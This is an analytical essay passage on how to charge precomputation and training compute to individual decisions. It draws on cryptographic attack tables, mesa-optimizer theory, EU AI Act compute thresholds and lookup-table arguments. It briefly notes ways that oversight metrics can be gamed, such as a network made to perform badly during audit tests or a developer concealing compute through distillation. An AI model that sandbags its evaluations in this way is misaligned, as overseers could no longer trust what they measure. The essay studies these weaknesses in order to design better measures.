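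Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes raised the problem a few weeks before Bernstein and Lange first announced their results in 2012. According to Bernstein and Lange, Koblitz and Menezes objected to a security proof for NMAC, a method of authenticating messages. The proof shows that if a fast attack on NMAC exists, so does a fast attack on the hash function inside it, but it gives no fast way to get the second from the first. The best attack anyone can find on NMAC might therefore be much faster than the best one anyone can find on the hash function.

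Koblitz and Menezes then pointed out that a fast attack with a success probability of about $2^{-64}$ should exist against any function with a 128-bit key, though nobody will ever find it. This contradicted the assumptions behind the proof. Bernstein and Lange extended the argument to attacks that usually succeed and to other kinds of systems. They think that most security proofs can be repaired, and that the troublesome cases Koblitz and Menezes found are unusual.

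Bernstein and Lange argue that preparation shouldn't be ignored just because an attacker can spread it over many targets, and they give P-256 as an example. If an attacker used the tables on $2^{40}$ targets, about a trillion, each target's share of the preparation would be $2^{130}$ steps, compared with about $2^{85}$ for the attack itself. That share would fall below the attack's own steps only with more than $2^{85}$ targets.

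Underestimating the computation an attack requires can make users less secure, although it is also defended as cautious. Users have limited computing time for security and must decide where to use it. The signature system DSA uses two primes, commonly recommended to be 3,072 and 256 bits, and larger primes make it slower. Ignoring preparation makes the smaller prime look like the weak point. A user who can barely run DSA at the recommended sizes would then enlarge the smaller prime to about 330 bits and shrink the larger one to 2,705, which makes real attacks easier.

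### Ways to charge for the preparation

Bernstein and Lange considered several options, including keeping the definition and accepting the lower security ratings. But then a system with an attack that takes $2^{60}$ steps to run and $2^{300}$ steps to find would rank as less secure than one with a $2^{70}$ attack that anyone can write down.

If cryptographers measure computation in logic gates instead of program steps, a single lookup in a large table takes much more of it. But this hardly affects these attacks, because they can do their lookups in large batches. Cryptographers could also require one attack to work against a whole family of ciphers, so that nobody could prepare for a particular one. But then they couldn't say how secure AES itself is, even though AES is the cipher people use.

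A more radical option is to stop defining security and only prove how to convert an attack on one system into an attack on another. Bernstein and Lange found that such theorems either still allow computation done in advance or must give every conversion explicitly, a requirement that rules out many standard proofs.

They recommend two changes. The first is to measure an attack by the chip area it needs multiplied by its running time. A large table takes up area that could hold processors instead. For P-256, an attacker with room for $Z$ stored points does best by running about $Z$ searches in parallel, and area multiplied by time comes to about $2^{128}$ with or without preparation. Galbraith, in *Security levels in cryptography*, also recommends counting storage and memory access, and traces the idea in code-breaking to a 2004 paper by Michael Wiener. However, this measure does not penalize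 the 24-byte string, which takes up almost no space.

Under the second change, called constructivity, an attack counts only if a small program could produce it at limited cost. A short program can generate Hellman's tables for AES, but running it takes about $2^{128}$ steps, so any cost limit below that excludes the attack. The program must be small because a large one could simply contain the finished attack.

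One objection is that humans have written gigabytes of software, so real attackers may not count as small programs. Bernstein and Lange respond by conjecturing that a small program could simulate a world where intelligent life evolves and looks for attacks.

Attacking many targets together saves computation even when preparation is counted. If $U$ people encrypt the same message with different AES keys, finding all the keys takes about as much chip area and time as finding one, as long as $U$ is not too large. With a million keys, the computation per key falls from $2^{128}$ to about $2^{108}$. Bernstein (2015), in *Break a dozen secret keys, get a million more for free*, argues that such batch attacks are often much more efficient than attacks on single targets.

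### How much preparation a fast attack must have

Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan (2018), in *The Discrete Logarithm Problem with Preprocessing*, proved that for one class of attacks, a short running time requires a minimum amount of preparation. They studied generic algorithms, which use only the group operation, such as multiplication modulo $p$, and no other facts about the numbers involved. Let $N$ be the number of elements in the group, $S$ the size in bits of the stored advice, $T$ the running time once the target is known, $P$ the preparation time and $\varepsilon$ the probability of success. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, every such algorithm must satisfy

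$$ST^2 \ge \varepsilon N \qquad\text{and}\qquad PT + T^2 \ge \varepsilon N.$$

A reliable attack that runs in far fewer than $\sqrt{N}$ steps therefore needs at least about $N/T$ steps of preparation. On a 256-bit curve such as P-256, an attack that runs in $2^{86}$ steps needs about $2^{170}$ steps of preparation, so Bernstein and Lange's attack is close to the best possible. An attack that runs in $2^{64}$ steps would need at least $2^{192}$ steps of preparation and $2^{128}$ bits of advice.

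The proof of the bound on advice treats the group as a random table that gives each element a label. A random table has no description much shorter than the table itself. Suppose an algorithm could find discrete logarithms quickly with little advice. One could then describe the table by writing down the advice and the answers to the algorithm's queries, and letting the algorithm work out other entries. If $S$ and $T$ were too small, this description would be shorter than is possible for a random table.

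The best known attacks on standard elliptic curves are generic, but the number field sieve is not. It relies on some integers factoring into small primes, so these bounds do not apply to Logjam. *The Structured Generic-Group Model* (Corrigan-Gibbs, Henzinger and Wu) takes a step towards covering such methods. It proves that an algorithm exploiting special structure in at most a fraction $\delta$ of the elements still needs at least about $1/\delta$ steps, or $\sqrt{N}$ if that is smaller.

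### Stored tables and trained networks

A trained network resembles these attacks because it can need little computation at run time after a very large amount in advance. But the area-time measure would work less well for networks. Hellman's tables for AES have about as many entries as the attack has steps, so counting storage makes a large difference. The ChessBench network stores the results of 24 years of Stockfish's search in 270 million parameters, and counting that memory would reflect very little of the earlier work. In this respect, the network is more like the 24-byte string. A limit on the resources used by the program that produces the weights would count the earlier work, because that program runs both the search and the training.

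Code-breaking tables are also much more specialized than trained networks. A database for one prime is useless for another, and the common practice of mixing random data into each message defeats Hellman's tables. Networks can handle many problems not in their training data, and their performance declines gradually as problems become less familiar. The small ChessBench network, for instance, was weaker at Fischer random chess but could still play it. A slight change to the problem may therefore make an attacker's preparation useless but only weaken a trained agent.

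An attacker using a precomputed table can tell when it has failed, because one test decryption shows whether the key is right. A chess network, by contrast, always produces a move, and its output doesn't reliably show whether that move is a blunder.

The theory of trained networks also has no counterpart to the $N/T$ bound. The Hex results relate training to search, but only through a curve fitted to one family of programs. A better design can reach the same strength with less computation, as Leela-CF's did in chess. An auditor who knows an agent's performance and its compute per decision therefore cannot work out the minimum compute its training required. Code-breaking has the same uncertainty where the generic bounds do not apply. By 2017, better software had cut the slowest stage of Logjam's preparation from 60,000 core-hours to 9,000.

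## Ways to divide training compute among decisions

The compute per key that Hellman's tables add depends on how many keys the attacker later finds. The same problem arises when dividing an agent's training compute among its decisions.

As in the Hex calculation, $T$ is the training compute, $D$ the number of decisions and $t$ the compute per decision. An allocation rule adds a share of the training compute to each $t$. A good rule would meet four criteria. The shares should add up to $T$. An auditor should be able to calculate a decision's share when the agent makes the decision. A developer shouldn't be able to lower that share without reducing the optimization behind the decision. A decision that relies heavily on training should get a larger share than one that a barely trained agent would also have made.

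### Equal shares

The simplest rule divides training compute equally, so each decision's share is $T/D$. AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run used about 9.3 trillion network evaluations. If the finished network plays a million moves, each move's share is 9.3 million evaluations. If it plays 5.8 billion moves, about as many as in its practice games, each share is 1,600 evaluations, the size of one practice search. The same network making the same move in the same position can therefore have a different share, depending on how many moves it plays in total.

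The share therefore depends on what happens after the decision. Accountants handle a machine in this way by forecasting how long it will last, but weights don't wear out, and anyone with a copy can keep using them. An auditor could instead divide by the number of decisions so far, so that decision number $d$ carries $T/d$. That charge is known at the time, but the charges then add up to

$$T\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{D}\right) \approx T(\ln D + 0.58),$$

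which is 14.4 times the actual training compute after a million moves.

Equal shares are also easy to shrink by adding moves. Suppose a developer expects a million moves against real opponents and has the network play another 5.8 billion against itself without search. The extra moves use 5.8 billion evaluations, about 0.06% of the training compute, but they cut each real move's share from 9.3 million evaluations to 1,600.

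An auditor could exclude such moves, but would then need to define a real decision. For a language model, it is unclear even whether to count each token or each reply as a decision. Counting by token assigns a 400-token apology 100 times as much training compute as a four-token diagnosis, while counting by reply assigns them equal amounts.

### Marginal cost

The marginal compute of a decision is the extra compute needed to make one more. Once training is over, this is just $t$, so the decision is assigned no training compute. An auditor can calculate this immediately, but the rule ignores all the earlier search that went into a network such as ChessBench's.

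One might object that developers choose how much to train with future use in mind, so each expected decision causes a little training. In the Hex calculation, this makes no difference to the marginal cost. The smallest total compute for $D$ decisions at a fixed strength is

$$C^*(D) = \min_T\,\big[\,T + D\,k\,T^{-\alpha}\,\big], \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{dC^*}{dD} = k\,T^{-\alpha} = t.$$

At the minimum, a small increase in training compute equals the search compute it saves, so the two effects cancel and the marginal compute of a decision is just $t$. Over all $D$ decisions, these marginal amounts add up to $Dt$, which includes none of the training compute.

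A developer can reduce the compute each additional decision takes by doing more of the work during training. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, predicted that penalizing a network's running time would encourage this, because training would work out more rules in advance instead of producing a network that searches. Labiosa and Hanna's agents fit that prediction, since they stopped calling their planner once they could learn from its results.

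### Credit and debt

The computer scientist Robert Tarjan used "amortized" in another sense in *Amortized Computational Complexity* (1985). He wanted to bound the total running time of a series of operations when a few of them are very slow.

One example is a stack, a list in which a program adds and removes items only at one end. Suppose each operation removes any number of items and then adds one, and each addition or removal takes one step. An operation that removes 999 items takes 1,000 steps, but it can happen only after 999 earlier operations have added those items. Tarjan's method counts two steps for every operation, one for adding the item and one held as credit for removing it later. A series of $m$ operations starting with an empty stack therefore takes at most $2m$ steps.

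More generally, the method assigns a number $\Phi$, called the potential, to each state of the data. If operation $i$ actually takes $c_i$ steps, its charge is

$$a_i = c_i + \Phi_i - \Phi_{i-1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \sum_{i=1}^m c_i = \sum_{i=1}^m a_i + \Phi_0 - \Phi_m.$$

In the stack example, $\Phi$ is the number of items on the stack. The charges cover the actual work as long as $\Phi$ does not end lower than it started.

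A network's training uses the most compute of any operation, and it comes first. To assign that compute to later decisions, the potential has to fall by $T$ during training and then rise by a fixed amount $s$ with each decision. If $s$ is 1,600 evaluations, the potential for AlphaGo Zero's network returns to its starting value after 5.8 billion moves. If DeepMind retires the network sooner, some of the training compute is never assigned to a move. If the network plays on, either the total assigned exceeds $T$ or later moves are assigned no training compute, although the network hasn't changed.

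Training could also be treated as stored credit, some of which is used each time the network answers without a search. When an operation removes an item from a stack, the item's credit goes with it. A move, however, leaves the network's skill unchanged, so nothing in the network determines how much credit the move used. The designer has to choose $s$, and a small $s$ makes every decision appear to use little compute. This freedom is harmless in Tarjan's problem because any valid potential gives a correct bound on the total.

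### Dividing training among kinds of situations

Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimizer", which Taufeeque and colleagues later applied to their Sokoban network. Hubinger and colleagues used a simple model to predict when training will produce a mesa-optimizer, and this model also divides training among the situations the network may face.

The model measures optimization in bits. Each bit halves the set of remaining candidates, so picking one policy out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. Training supplies $P$ bits in total, and the environment has $N$ different instances, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training spends $f(x)$ bits on making the network able to apply $x$ bits of its own optimization at run time. It spends the rest on tuning the network's responses, divided equally among the instances. The optimization applied to each instance is then

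$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

The second term isn't divided by $N$, because the network can direct all its run-time optimization at the instance in front of it. To find the best $x$, set the derivative to zero:

$$-\frac{f'(x)}{N} + 1 = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad f'(x) = N.$$

An extra bit of run-time optimization is therefore worth building if it takes fewer than $N$ bits of training, because using $N$ bits for tuning would also give every instance one bit. The point where the next bit takes exactly $N$ bits to build is a maximum if each additional bit is harder to build than the last.

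Suppose $f(x) = x^2$ and $P = 1{,}000{,}000$. Then $2x = N$, and the model gives:

| Instances $N$ | Run-time bits $x$ | Training bits spent on the optimizer | Tuning bits per instance | Total per instance | Total with tuning alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 2,500 | 9,975 | 10,025 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 250,000 | 750 | 1,250 | 1,000 |

Run-time optimization supplies 0.5% of the bits in the first case and 40% in the second. Since $f(x)$ cannot exceed $P$, the network can have at most 1,000 run-time bits. It reaches that limit at 2,000 instances, where all the training goes into the optimizer rather than tuning.

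Unlike equal shares, the model divides training compute among kinds of situations rather than among decisions, so playing the same opening a million times doesn't lower the share. But Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that $N$ is somewhat vague, since an environment can be divided into instances at several levels. For the same $x$, counting the eight rotations and reflections of a Go position as one instance gives a tuning share eight times as large as counting them separately.

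The per-instance totals also leave out the part of the training that went into the optimizer, although every instance benefits from it. With 1,000 instances, that part was 250,000 of the million bits.

Readers raised several objections to the model, and one asked how many times gradient descent halves the set of candidates. One could answer by finding the fraction of all weight settings that would perform at least as well as the trained weights, then counting the halvings, or bits, needed to reach that fraction. But this measures the result of training, so two runs that reach the same performance would get the same number of bits even if one used ten times as much compute.

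Another objection is to the assumption that $f(x)$ doesn't depend on the environment, since efficient search usually relies on knowledge of the problem. For instance, finding the longest path through a network of one-way roads is hard in general, but easy if no route leads back to its starting point. Hubinger and colleagues make the weaker claim that $f$ is relatively independent of the environment. The assumption matters because if $f(x)$ were $Nx^2/1000$, the best $x$ would be 500 for any number of instances, and diverse environments would no longer favour run-time optimization.

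A reader also doubted that a learned search would generalize well, because it needs to know the available options, predict their consequences and judge how good they are. This reader expected that a large enough collection of learned rules could reach any level of performance on realistic tasks. Another reader replied with an artificial game in which players take turns adding a letter to a string. A cryptographic function scrambles the string after each turn, and one bit of the final string decides the winner. The scrambling leaves no obvious pattern to learn, so search seems necessary.

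### Search-equivalent compute

Another approach measures the search that training has replaced, without dividing $T$. A policy's search-equivalent compute is the amount of search a reference agent would need at decision time to match the policy's performance.

Take a mate-in-five puzzle that BT4 solves in a single pass. The winning line is nine half-moves long. With 30 legal moves in each position, a reference program that tries everything examines $30^9$ lines, or about 20 trillion. Alpha-beta pruning, if it happens to try the best moves first, needs only about

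$$30^5 + 30^4 \approx 25 \text{ million}.$$

The choice of reference changes the result for this one move by a factor of nearly 800,000.

Search-equivalent compute also depends on which trained network the reference search uses. Leela-CF, which chooses moves by value without search, rates about the same as AlphaZero with 400 simulations, so its search-equivalent compute is about 400 AlphaZero simulations. But the Leela engine that Ruoss and colleagues tested starts from a stronger policy. If each doubling of search adds the same number of rating points, that engine would match Leela-CF with about six simulations. If the reference search uses the policy being tested, one evaluation is always enough to match it.

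A fixed public reference would make the numbers comparable, but it might never match the network. In the fortress position described earlier, the search-equivalent compute of CF-240M's judgment is more than the 11 billion positions that Stockfish searched, but nobody knows how much more. A reference also needs a way to score the outcomes it explores. The rules of chess provide one, but nobody can write a program that searches the consequences of a business plan in the same way.

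Search-equivalent compute is hard to dilute with trivial moves, because the reference finds such a move almost immediately. The move gets a low number and doesn't affect the number for any other. The auditor also doesn't need training records. A developer could still make the network play badly during the test. Running the reference on every decision could also take far more compute than the agent uses, so in practice an auditor would have to test a sample of decisions and estimate the rest.

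The numbers need not add up to the training compute, $T$. If each move by AlphaGo Zero's network replaces a search of 1,600 evaluations, the total exceeds $T$ after 5.8 billion moves and keeps growing.

### Shapley shares

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint gain, which also works for dividing training compute among decisions. The decisions are added one at a time, and each is assigned the extra compute it requires. A decision's Shapley share is the average of the amounts it is assigned over all possible orders.

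If every decision needs the whole of training, Shapley's rule divides the training compute $T$ equally. The first decision in a random order is assigned all of $T$, and the others are assigned none. Each of the $D$ decisions has a $1/D$ chance of coming first, so its share is $T/D$.

The result changes if some decisions need less training than others. Economists have used the rule to divide the cost of a runway among aircraft of different sizes. All the aircraft share the cost of the first stretch, but only the large ones share the cost of the end. Developers often save snapshots of a network during training, and an auditor could use them to find the earliest point at which the network would have made the same decision. The auditor could then divide the compute for each stretch of training among the decisions that needed it.

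Suppose AlphaGo Zero's network plays a million moves. A snapshot taken after 1% of training would already have chosen 900,000 of them, and the other 100,000 need the full run. Dividing the evaluations from the first 1% of training among all million moves gives about 93,000 per move. The rest of training is divided among only the 100,000 hard moves, which adds 92 million evaluations to each. A move that depends on reading a ladder would probably be among the hard ones, since the network learned ladders late.

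The charges add up to $T$, and adding easy moves no longer does much to lower the charge for hard ones. If the developer adds 5.8 billion easy moves, the charge for an easy move falls from 93,000 evaluations to 16, but the charge for a hard move falls by only 0.1%. To lower the charge for a hard move substantially, the developer would have to add hard moves. The auditor still needs to know how many hard moves the network will make.

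Snapshots are also an imperfect guide to how much training compute a decision needed. An untrained network will sometimes pick the right move by luck, so the auditor should at least check that later snapshots keep choosing it.

The rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Charges add up to $T$ | Known at decision time | A way to lower the charge | Higher for decisions that rely more on training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
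| Equal shares | Yes | No | Add trivial decisions | No |
| Marginal cost | No | Yes | Move work into training | No |
| Fixed repayment of a debt | Only if repayment ends exactly | Yes | Choose a small repayment | No |
| Bits per kind of situation | No | Only with estimates of $P$, $f$ and $N$ | Divide the environment more finely | No |
| Search-equivalent compute | No | By estimate | Perform badly in tests | Yes |
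| Shapley shares with snapshots | Yes | No | Add difficult decisions | Yes |

The first two tests conflict for almost any rule. Suppose the charges must add up to $T$ whenever the agent stops, and no charge can change later. The agent might stop after one decision, so the first charge must be $T$ and every later charge must be zero. Any fairer division has to depend on future decisions, revise earlier charges or let the total differ from $T$.

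### What companies charge to a single prompt

AI companies must choose an allocation rule when they publish the environmental footprint of one prompt. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant uses 0.24 watt-hours. This includes the AI chips, their host computers, cooling, and idle machines that Google keeps ready for busy periods. Counting mainly the active chips gives 0.10 watt-hours.

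Idle machines use energy that, like the energy used in training, no particular prompt causes. Elsworth and colleagues divide the idle machines' energy among the prompts, so their figure is broader than the marginal energy of a prompt, but they leave training to future work. They report that energy per prompt fell by a factor of 33 in a year, which mostly reflects progress in serving the models. If a company achieved part of such a saving by training a smaller model for longer, this kind of measurement would count the saving but not the extra training.

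Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) gives emissions figures for both training and individual replies. Under the heading of training, it reports that the model Mistral Large 2 had caused 20,400 tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions, measured as carbon dioxide equivalent, by January 2025. A 400-token reply causes another 1.14 grams, which Mistral calls the marginal impact. The report does not divide the training emissions among the replies.

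If all 20,400 tonnes came from training, it would take about 18 billion replies to emit as much. Spread equally over a billion replies, training would add 20.4 grams to each, and over 100 billion it would add 0.2 grams. But the total may not cover training alone, because Mistral describes it as the footprint "after 18 months of usage". The Decoder's *Mistral AI publishes the first comprehensive life cycle assessment* interprets it as covering both training and operation. TechSpot's *How much pollution does AI create* reports that model development and use together caused 85.5% of the emissions, without separating the two.

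Mistral AI proposes a further indicator, the share of a model's total lifetime impact that comes from inference. This would settle how much of training's impact to assign to each reply. If the share is $r$ and inference for an average reply accounts for $m$ grams, the full footprint per reply is $m/r$. With $m = 1.14$ and $r = 50\%$, this would be 2.28 grams, half of it from training. Mistral wants companies to use the ratio to check that training is "amortized, and not wasted", but suggests making publication optional.

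Other assessments treat training separately. For example, *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) assesses pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from a large body of text.

### Training compute in European law

The European Union's AI Act uses total training compute to identify models that need closer supervision, so regulators don't have to divide it among a model's decisions. The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The model's provider must then notify the European Commission and assess the risks. The Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

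The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two definitions of training compute. For a model without systemic risk, it is the compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. To decide whether a model has systemic risk, providers should count all compute that contributed to its capabilities, with some exceptions.

These definitions can give very different totals. AlphaGo Zero is a useful example, although the rules don't cover it because it only plays Go. Updating its weights took less than 1% of the training compute, so the narrower definition would exclude nearly all of that compute. The broader one would include the self-play searches if DeepMind kept the games private.

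The European Commission requires providers to count the compute used to generate synthetic data (data produced by a program) only if the public cannot access the data. A provider that generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100, since it needed all of them to select the 10. Public synthetic data are exempt because they may be indistinguishable from other public data. By the same reasoning, someone who trains a network on the public ChessBench dataset could leave out the 24 years of Stockfish search used to create it.

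Providers may also leave out the compute that trained a parent model used in distillation. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter and token, this takes $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, which is above the threshold. The teacher then writes a trillion tokens, at two operations per parameter and token, and the company trains a student with 10 billion parameters on them:

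$$\underbrace{2 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{12}}_{\text{writing the data}} + \underbrace{6 \times 10^{10} \times 10^{12}}_{\text{training the student}} = 2.6 \times 10^{23}.$$

The student's total is about one fortieth of the threshold, but would exceed it if the teacher's training were included. The exception applies only to distillation. A provider that starts from another model's weights, or merges several models, must count the compute used to train those models.

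The European Commission accepts estimates of total training compute with an error of up to 30%. It can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if the model's capabilities justify it. A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

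The threshold may be out of date. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably exceed it within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

### How far back to count

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue that developers should count all the compute they spend to produce a model, including the training of any teacher. Otherwise a developer can train a capable student while keeping the official total small, which they call the "distillation loophole". Their example is the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Its developer partly distilled it from another of its models, DeepSeek-R1, but the widely quoted budget of $6 million excludes the compute for training R1. Casper, Bailey and Schreier credited the Commission's draft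 guidelines with counting the compute for training teachers, but the final version exempts it.

Counting all of a teacher model's training compute toward each student makes sense for a legal threshold, but not when the shares should sum to the compute actually used. If one teacher trains ten students, its training is counted ten times. Dividing the teacher's compute by ten avoids this, but it lets a developer lower each student's total by training more students, much as adding trivial decisions lowers each decision's total when compute is divided equally.

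Whether to count failed experiments is also disputed. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, recommends leaving out discarded versions of a model because the final weights don't explicitly contain information from them. The European Commission likewise exempts experiments that helped only through the lessons people learned from them. Casper and colleagues object that such exclusions would let developers hide much of their work.

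Some discarded versions do affect the result. A developer who trains ten networks and releases the best one has applied best-of-10 selection to whole networks. The Frontier Model Forum's rule would count only one of the ten runs. The Commission's treatment of discarded samples suggests counting all ten, since the developer needed them to make the selection.

Tracing every input would soon lead outside the company. A model may learn from public text that another model generated, and that model may have learned from a third. Casper and colleagues would exempt free public resources from the count, partly because their origins are often poorly documented. To prevent abuse, they suggest that regulators could still count resources that the same developer released recently, for instance in the six months before the project began. One proposal for limiting large training runs would trace all inputs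 back to September 2021 and count no compute for data that provably existed before then.

Without a cut-off, the count might extend back to evolution, because language models learn from text written by people, whose brains evolution shaped. Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as an analogy for training, since it produced both simple fixed responses in plants and human brains, which can themselves optimize. If someone estimated evolution's computation at $10^{40}$ operations and added it to the totals for two models trained with $10^{24}$ and $10^{26}$ operations, the new totals would differ by only about one part in $10^{14}$, although one model had 100 times as much training compute as the other. An auditor comparing two models can leave out any computation that both inherited.

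## Whether a measure of effort must count training

Someone measuring effort has to divide training compute among decisions only if the measure includes it. There are good arguments for leaving it out, for including it, and for measuring effort by something other than computation.

### The case for counting only per-decision compute

Per-decision compute is easy to measure. A meter can count operations while the agent works and stop the agent when it reaches a limit. Measuring training compute requires records that may go back years, and every rule for dividing it among decisions has some flaw.

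Training is also over by the time the agent makes a decision, so charging for it cannot make the agent choose a milder plan. Suppose the agent picks the plan $a$ with the highest value of

$$U(a) - \lambda\,\big(t(a) + s\big),$$

where $U(a)$ is how well the plan does the task, $t(a)$ is the compute used to find it, $s$ is the decision's share of training compute and $\lambda$ is the price. Because $s$ is the same for every plan, it does not affect which one comes out on top.

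In Kinniment's ticket game, a player who pays 0.02 per ticket stops at 0.8 and expects 0.80 after costs. Adding an entry fee of 0.30 for past training reduces that to 0.50, but the player still stops at 0.8, because the fee doesn't change the price of the next ticket or how much it is likely to add. A fee above 0.80 would keep the player from playing.

Millidge's post for Conjecture gives another reason to track the computation used at decision time. With enough of it, a direct optimizer can behave in ways unrelated to its past behaviour, because a deeper search may find a plan unlike any it has used before. Current networks, by contrast, do not generalize arbitrarily far from their training data, and more training compute mostly gives a closer fit to the same data. Millidge argues that if dangerous behaviour is rare in the data, a closer fit should make the agent safer, and the main remaining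 risk is that it generalizes wrongly.

Millidge gives the example of asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that solves AI alignment. A model trained on today's internet has learned what people today would write if they imagined such a book. Training it to predict that text more accurately brings it no closer to the real solution. Millidge also expects fewer sudden jumps in ability from amortized agents. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and a lot of computation, while a network that learns from examples needs millions of games.

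*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) makes the related claim that language models succeed at a task if and only if their training data contain sufficiently similar tasks. A task's rarity should then predict a model's failures better than it predicts a person's. The paper's example is "chmess", a game like chess with slightly different rules. The small ChessBench network fits this prediction, since it lost 515 rating points when the pieces started in a shuffled order. But the claim depends on what counts as similar. GPT-2 Small learned to multiply nine-digit numbers from about one in a trillion of the possible pairs, so for multiplication, "similar" can only mean that the same procedure works.

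### Does a trained network stay close to its data?

Millidge's argument assumes that an amortized agent does no powerful search of its own, but he admits in a postscript that this may be false. For some problems, the best way for a network to match the solutions in its data may be to solve each problem directly. Millidge mentions language models that learned to do linear regression (fitting a line to data points), possibly by running several optimization steps inside the network. Overseers who assumed such a network was purely amortized would overestimate its safety.

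Millidge nevertheless expected powerful internal search to be difficult, because a forward pass has a fixed length and no loops. One reader replied that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer needs, and that the range of possible networks without loops is very large. Another thought that language models must do something close to search, since they imitate people who plan. A third answered that training on such a scale could also produce rules of thumb that only look like planning. The competing routes in the Sokoban network have since shown that training can produce a simple search, though in a network with loops. Language models can also carry results from one pass to the next by writing them down, a possibility Millidge considers in the postscript.

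Reinforcement learning raises a separate problem because the agent generates its own training data. A reader pointed out that developers with more compute would use much of it to give the agent more experience. If that experience includes the unwanted solutions that a direct optimizer would find, the agent learns to produce them. AlphaGo Zero's network stayed close to its training data, but that data came from 29 million games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself using search. To predict such an agent from its data, someone would have to inspect the data and remove the dangerous parts, which the reader suspected would be as hard as removing them from a search.

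Another critic objected that any behaviour can be described as modelling a distribution. A dataset could in principle record exactly what a superintelligent planner would do, and a network that copied those actions would act like the planner. On this view, the safety that Millidge describes comes from the limits of current networks and the contents of current datasets.

Millidge's claim is therefore strongest for a network trained on ordinary human behaviour, because little search went into producing that data. It gives much less reason to ignore training when the data came from a search, as in most of the board-game programs.

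### A complete table of answers

In an extreme case, all the work happens before the question arrives. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) imagined a machine that could pass for a person in an hour of typed conversation. A very large team first writes down every possible hour-long conversation in which one side's replies are sensible. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line.

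Block concluded that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. A chess program that looked up its moves in a table of the best move for every position would raise the same problem for a measure of effort. It would play perfectly with one lookup per move, so a measure based on per-decision compute would rank the strongest possible player near the bottom.

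Block compares the machine to a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies without working them out. But the person at the other end of a radio thinks after hearing the question, whereas the programmers did their thinking before the conversation began. This difference affects how effort can be measured. If an agent sends its problems to another computer, a meter on that computer would record the work, but no meter running during the decision could record the work of building a table.

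Programmers use small tables of this kind all the time. Yudkowsky (2008), in *GAZP vs. GLUT*, gives the example of a table of the products of all pairs of numbers from 1 to 100, which has 10,000 entries. Such a table is worth building if a program will use it often, or if computation matters less while the program is starting up than while it runs. A penalty on per-decision compute creates the second condition.

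In a discussion of consciousness, Yudkowsky asked where a lookup table that talks like a person could have come from. If someone computed it from a model of a brain, the model explains the talk. If someone picked it out of a huge collection of random tables, the selection process explains it. The same reasoning applies to optimization. A person who generates random chess tables and tests them until one plays perfectly has done the search while testing. Without any search, the table could be right only by luck, and the odds of that are about 1 in $5 \times 10^{147}$ for just 100 positions with 30 legal moves and one best move each.

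Block rejects the objection that, by this reasoning, every machine's achievements belong to its makers. He holds that if programmers build a machine that can learn and solve problems, the intelligence it shows is its own, whereas a programmer thought of each clever reply in the table. A trained network falls between the two. The ChessBench network, for instance, also plays well in positions that Stockfish never scored for it.

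McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, doubts that the table is as trivial as Block thinks. Suppose scientists had an ordinary program that modelled a human mind. Another program could convert it into a table by computing all its answers in advance, so nobody would have to think of any replies. McDermott argues that anyone who grants mental states to the original program should grant them to the table too.

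If a converter replaced a chess program's search with stored results, the program would make the same moves, but a measure that counts only compute per decision would fall almost to zero. This is probably the best argument for counting training, and it does not depend on whether the program has mental states.

### Tables that are too large to exist

Complete tables are impossible for most interesting tasks. Yudkowsky calculates that a table of all 20-remark conversations, with ten words per remark and a vocabulary of 850 words, needs $850^{200}$ entries, or about $7.6 \times 10^{585}$. McDermott considers an hour of conversation with more realistic remarks and gets a tree with more than $10^{17{,}000}$ nodes. Both numbers far exceed the volume of the observable universe in cubic Planck lengths, which is about $2 \times 10^{185}$, even though a Planck length is far smaller than an atom.

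Compressing a complete lookup table does not make it small enough. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* points out that even a table stored in the most efficient code grows with the number of entries, so beyond some size a program that computes the answers is shorter. A limit on an agent's size therefore rules out a complete table. The ChessBench network learned from about 57 move values per parameter, so it has to use general rules to reproduce them, and it applies those rules at decision time. Its per-decision compute is a real part of how it finds a move, unlike the lookup in Block's machine.

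*LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits*, a post from early 2026, suggests that language models store many short procedures instead of answers. In 2019, its author would have expected systems as capable as today's to pursue goals relentlessly and find extreme solutions everywhere, but they mostly do not. The post suggests that the training process may hold all the optimization power, and asks whether training is then the dangerous part. It also mentions Garrabrant's conjecture that if a lookup table behaves like an agent, an optimizer must exist somewhere in its history.

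Readers agreed with much of the post's description but not with its reassuring conclusions. One noted that short procedures can be combined into any program. Another said that people also think mostly in simple steps, which add up to impressive results. The post concedes that long chains of written reasoning complicate its account.

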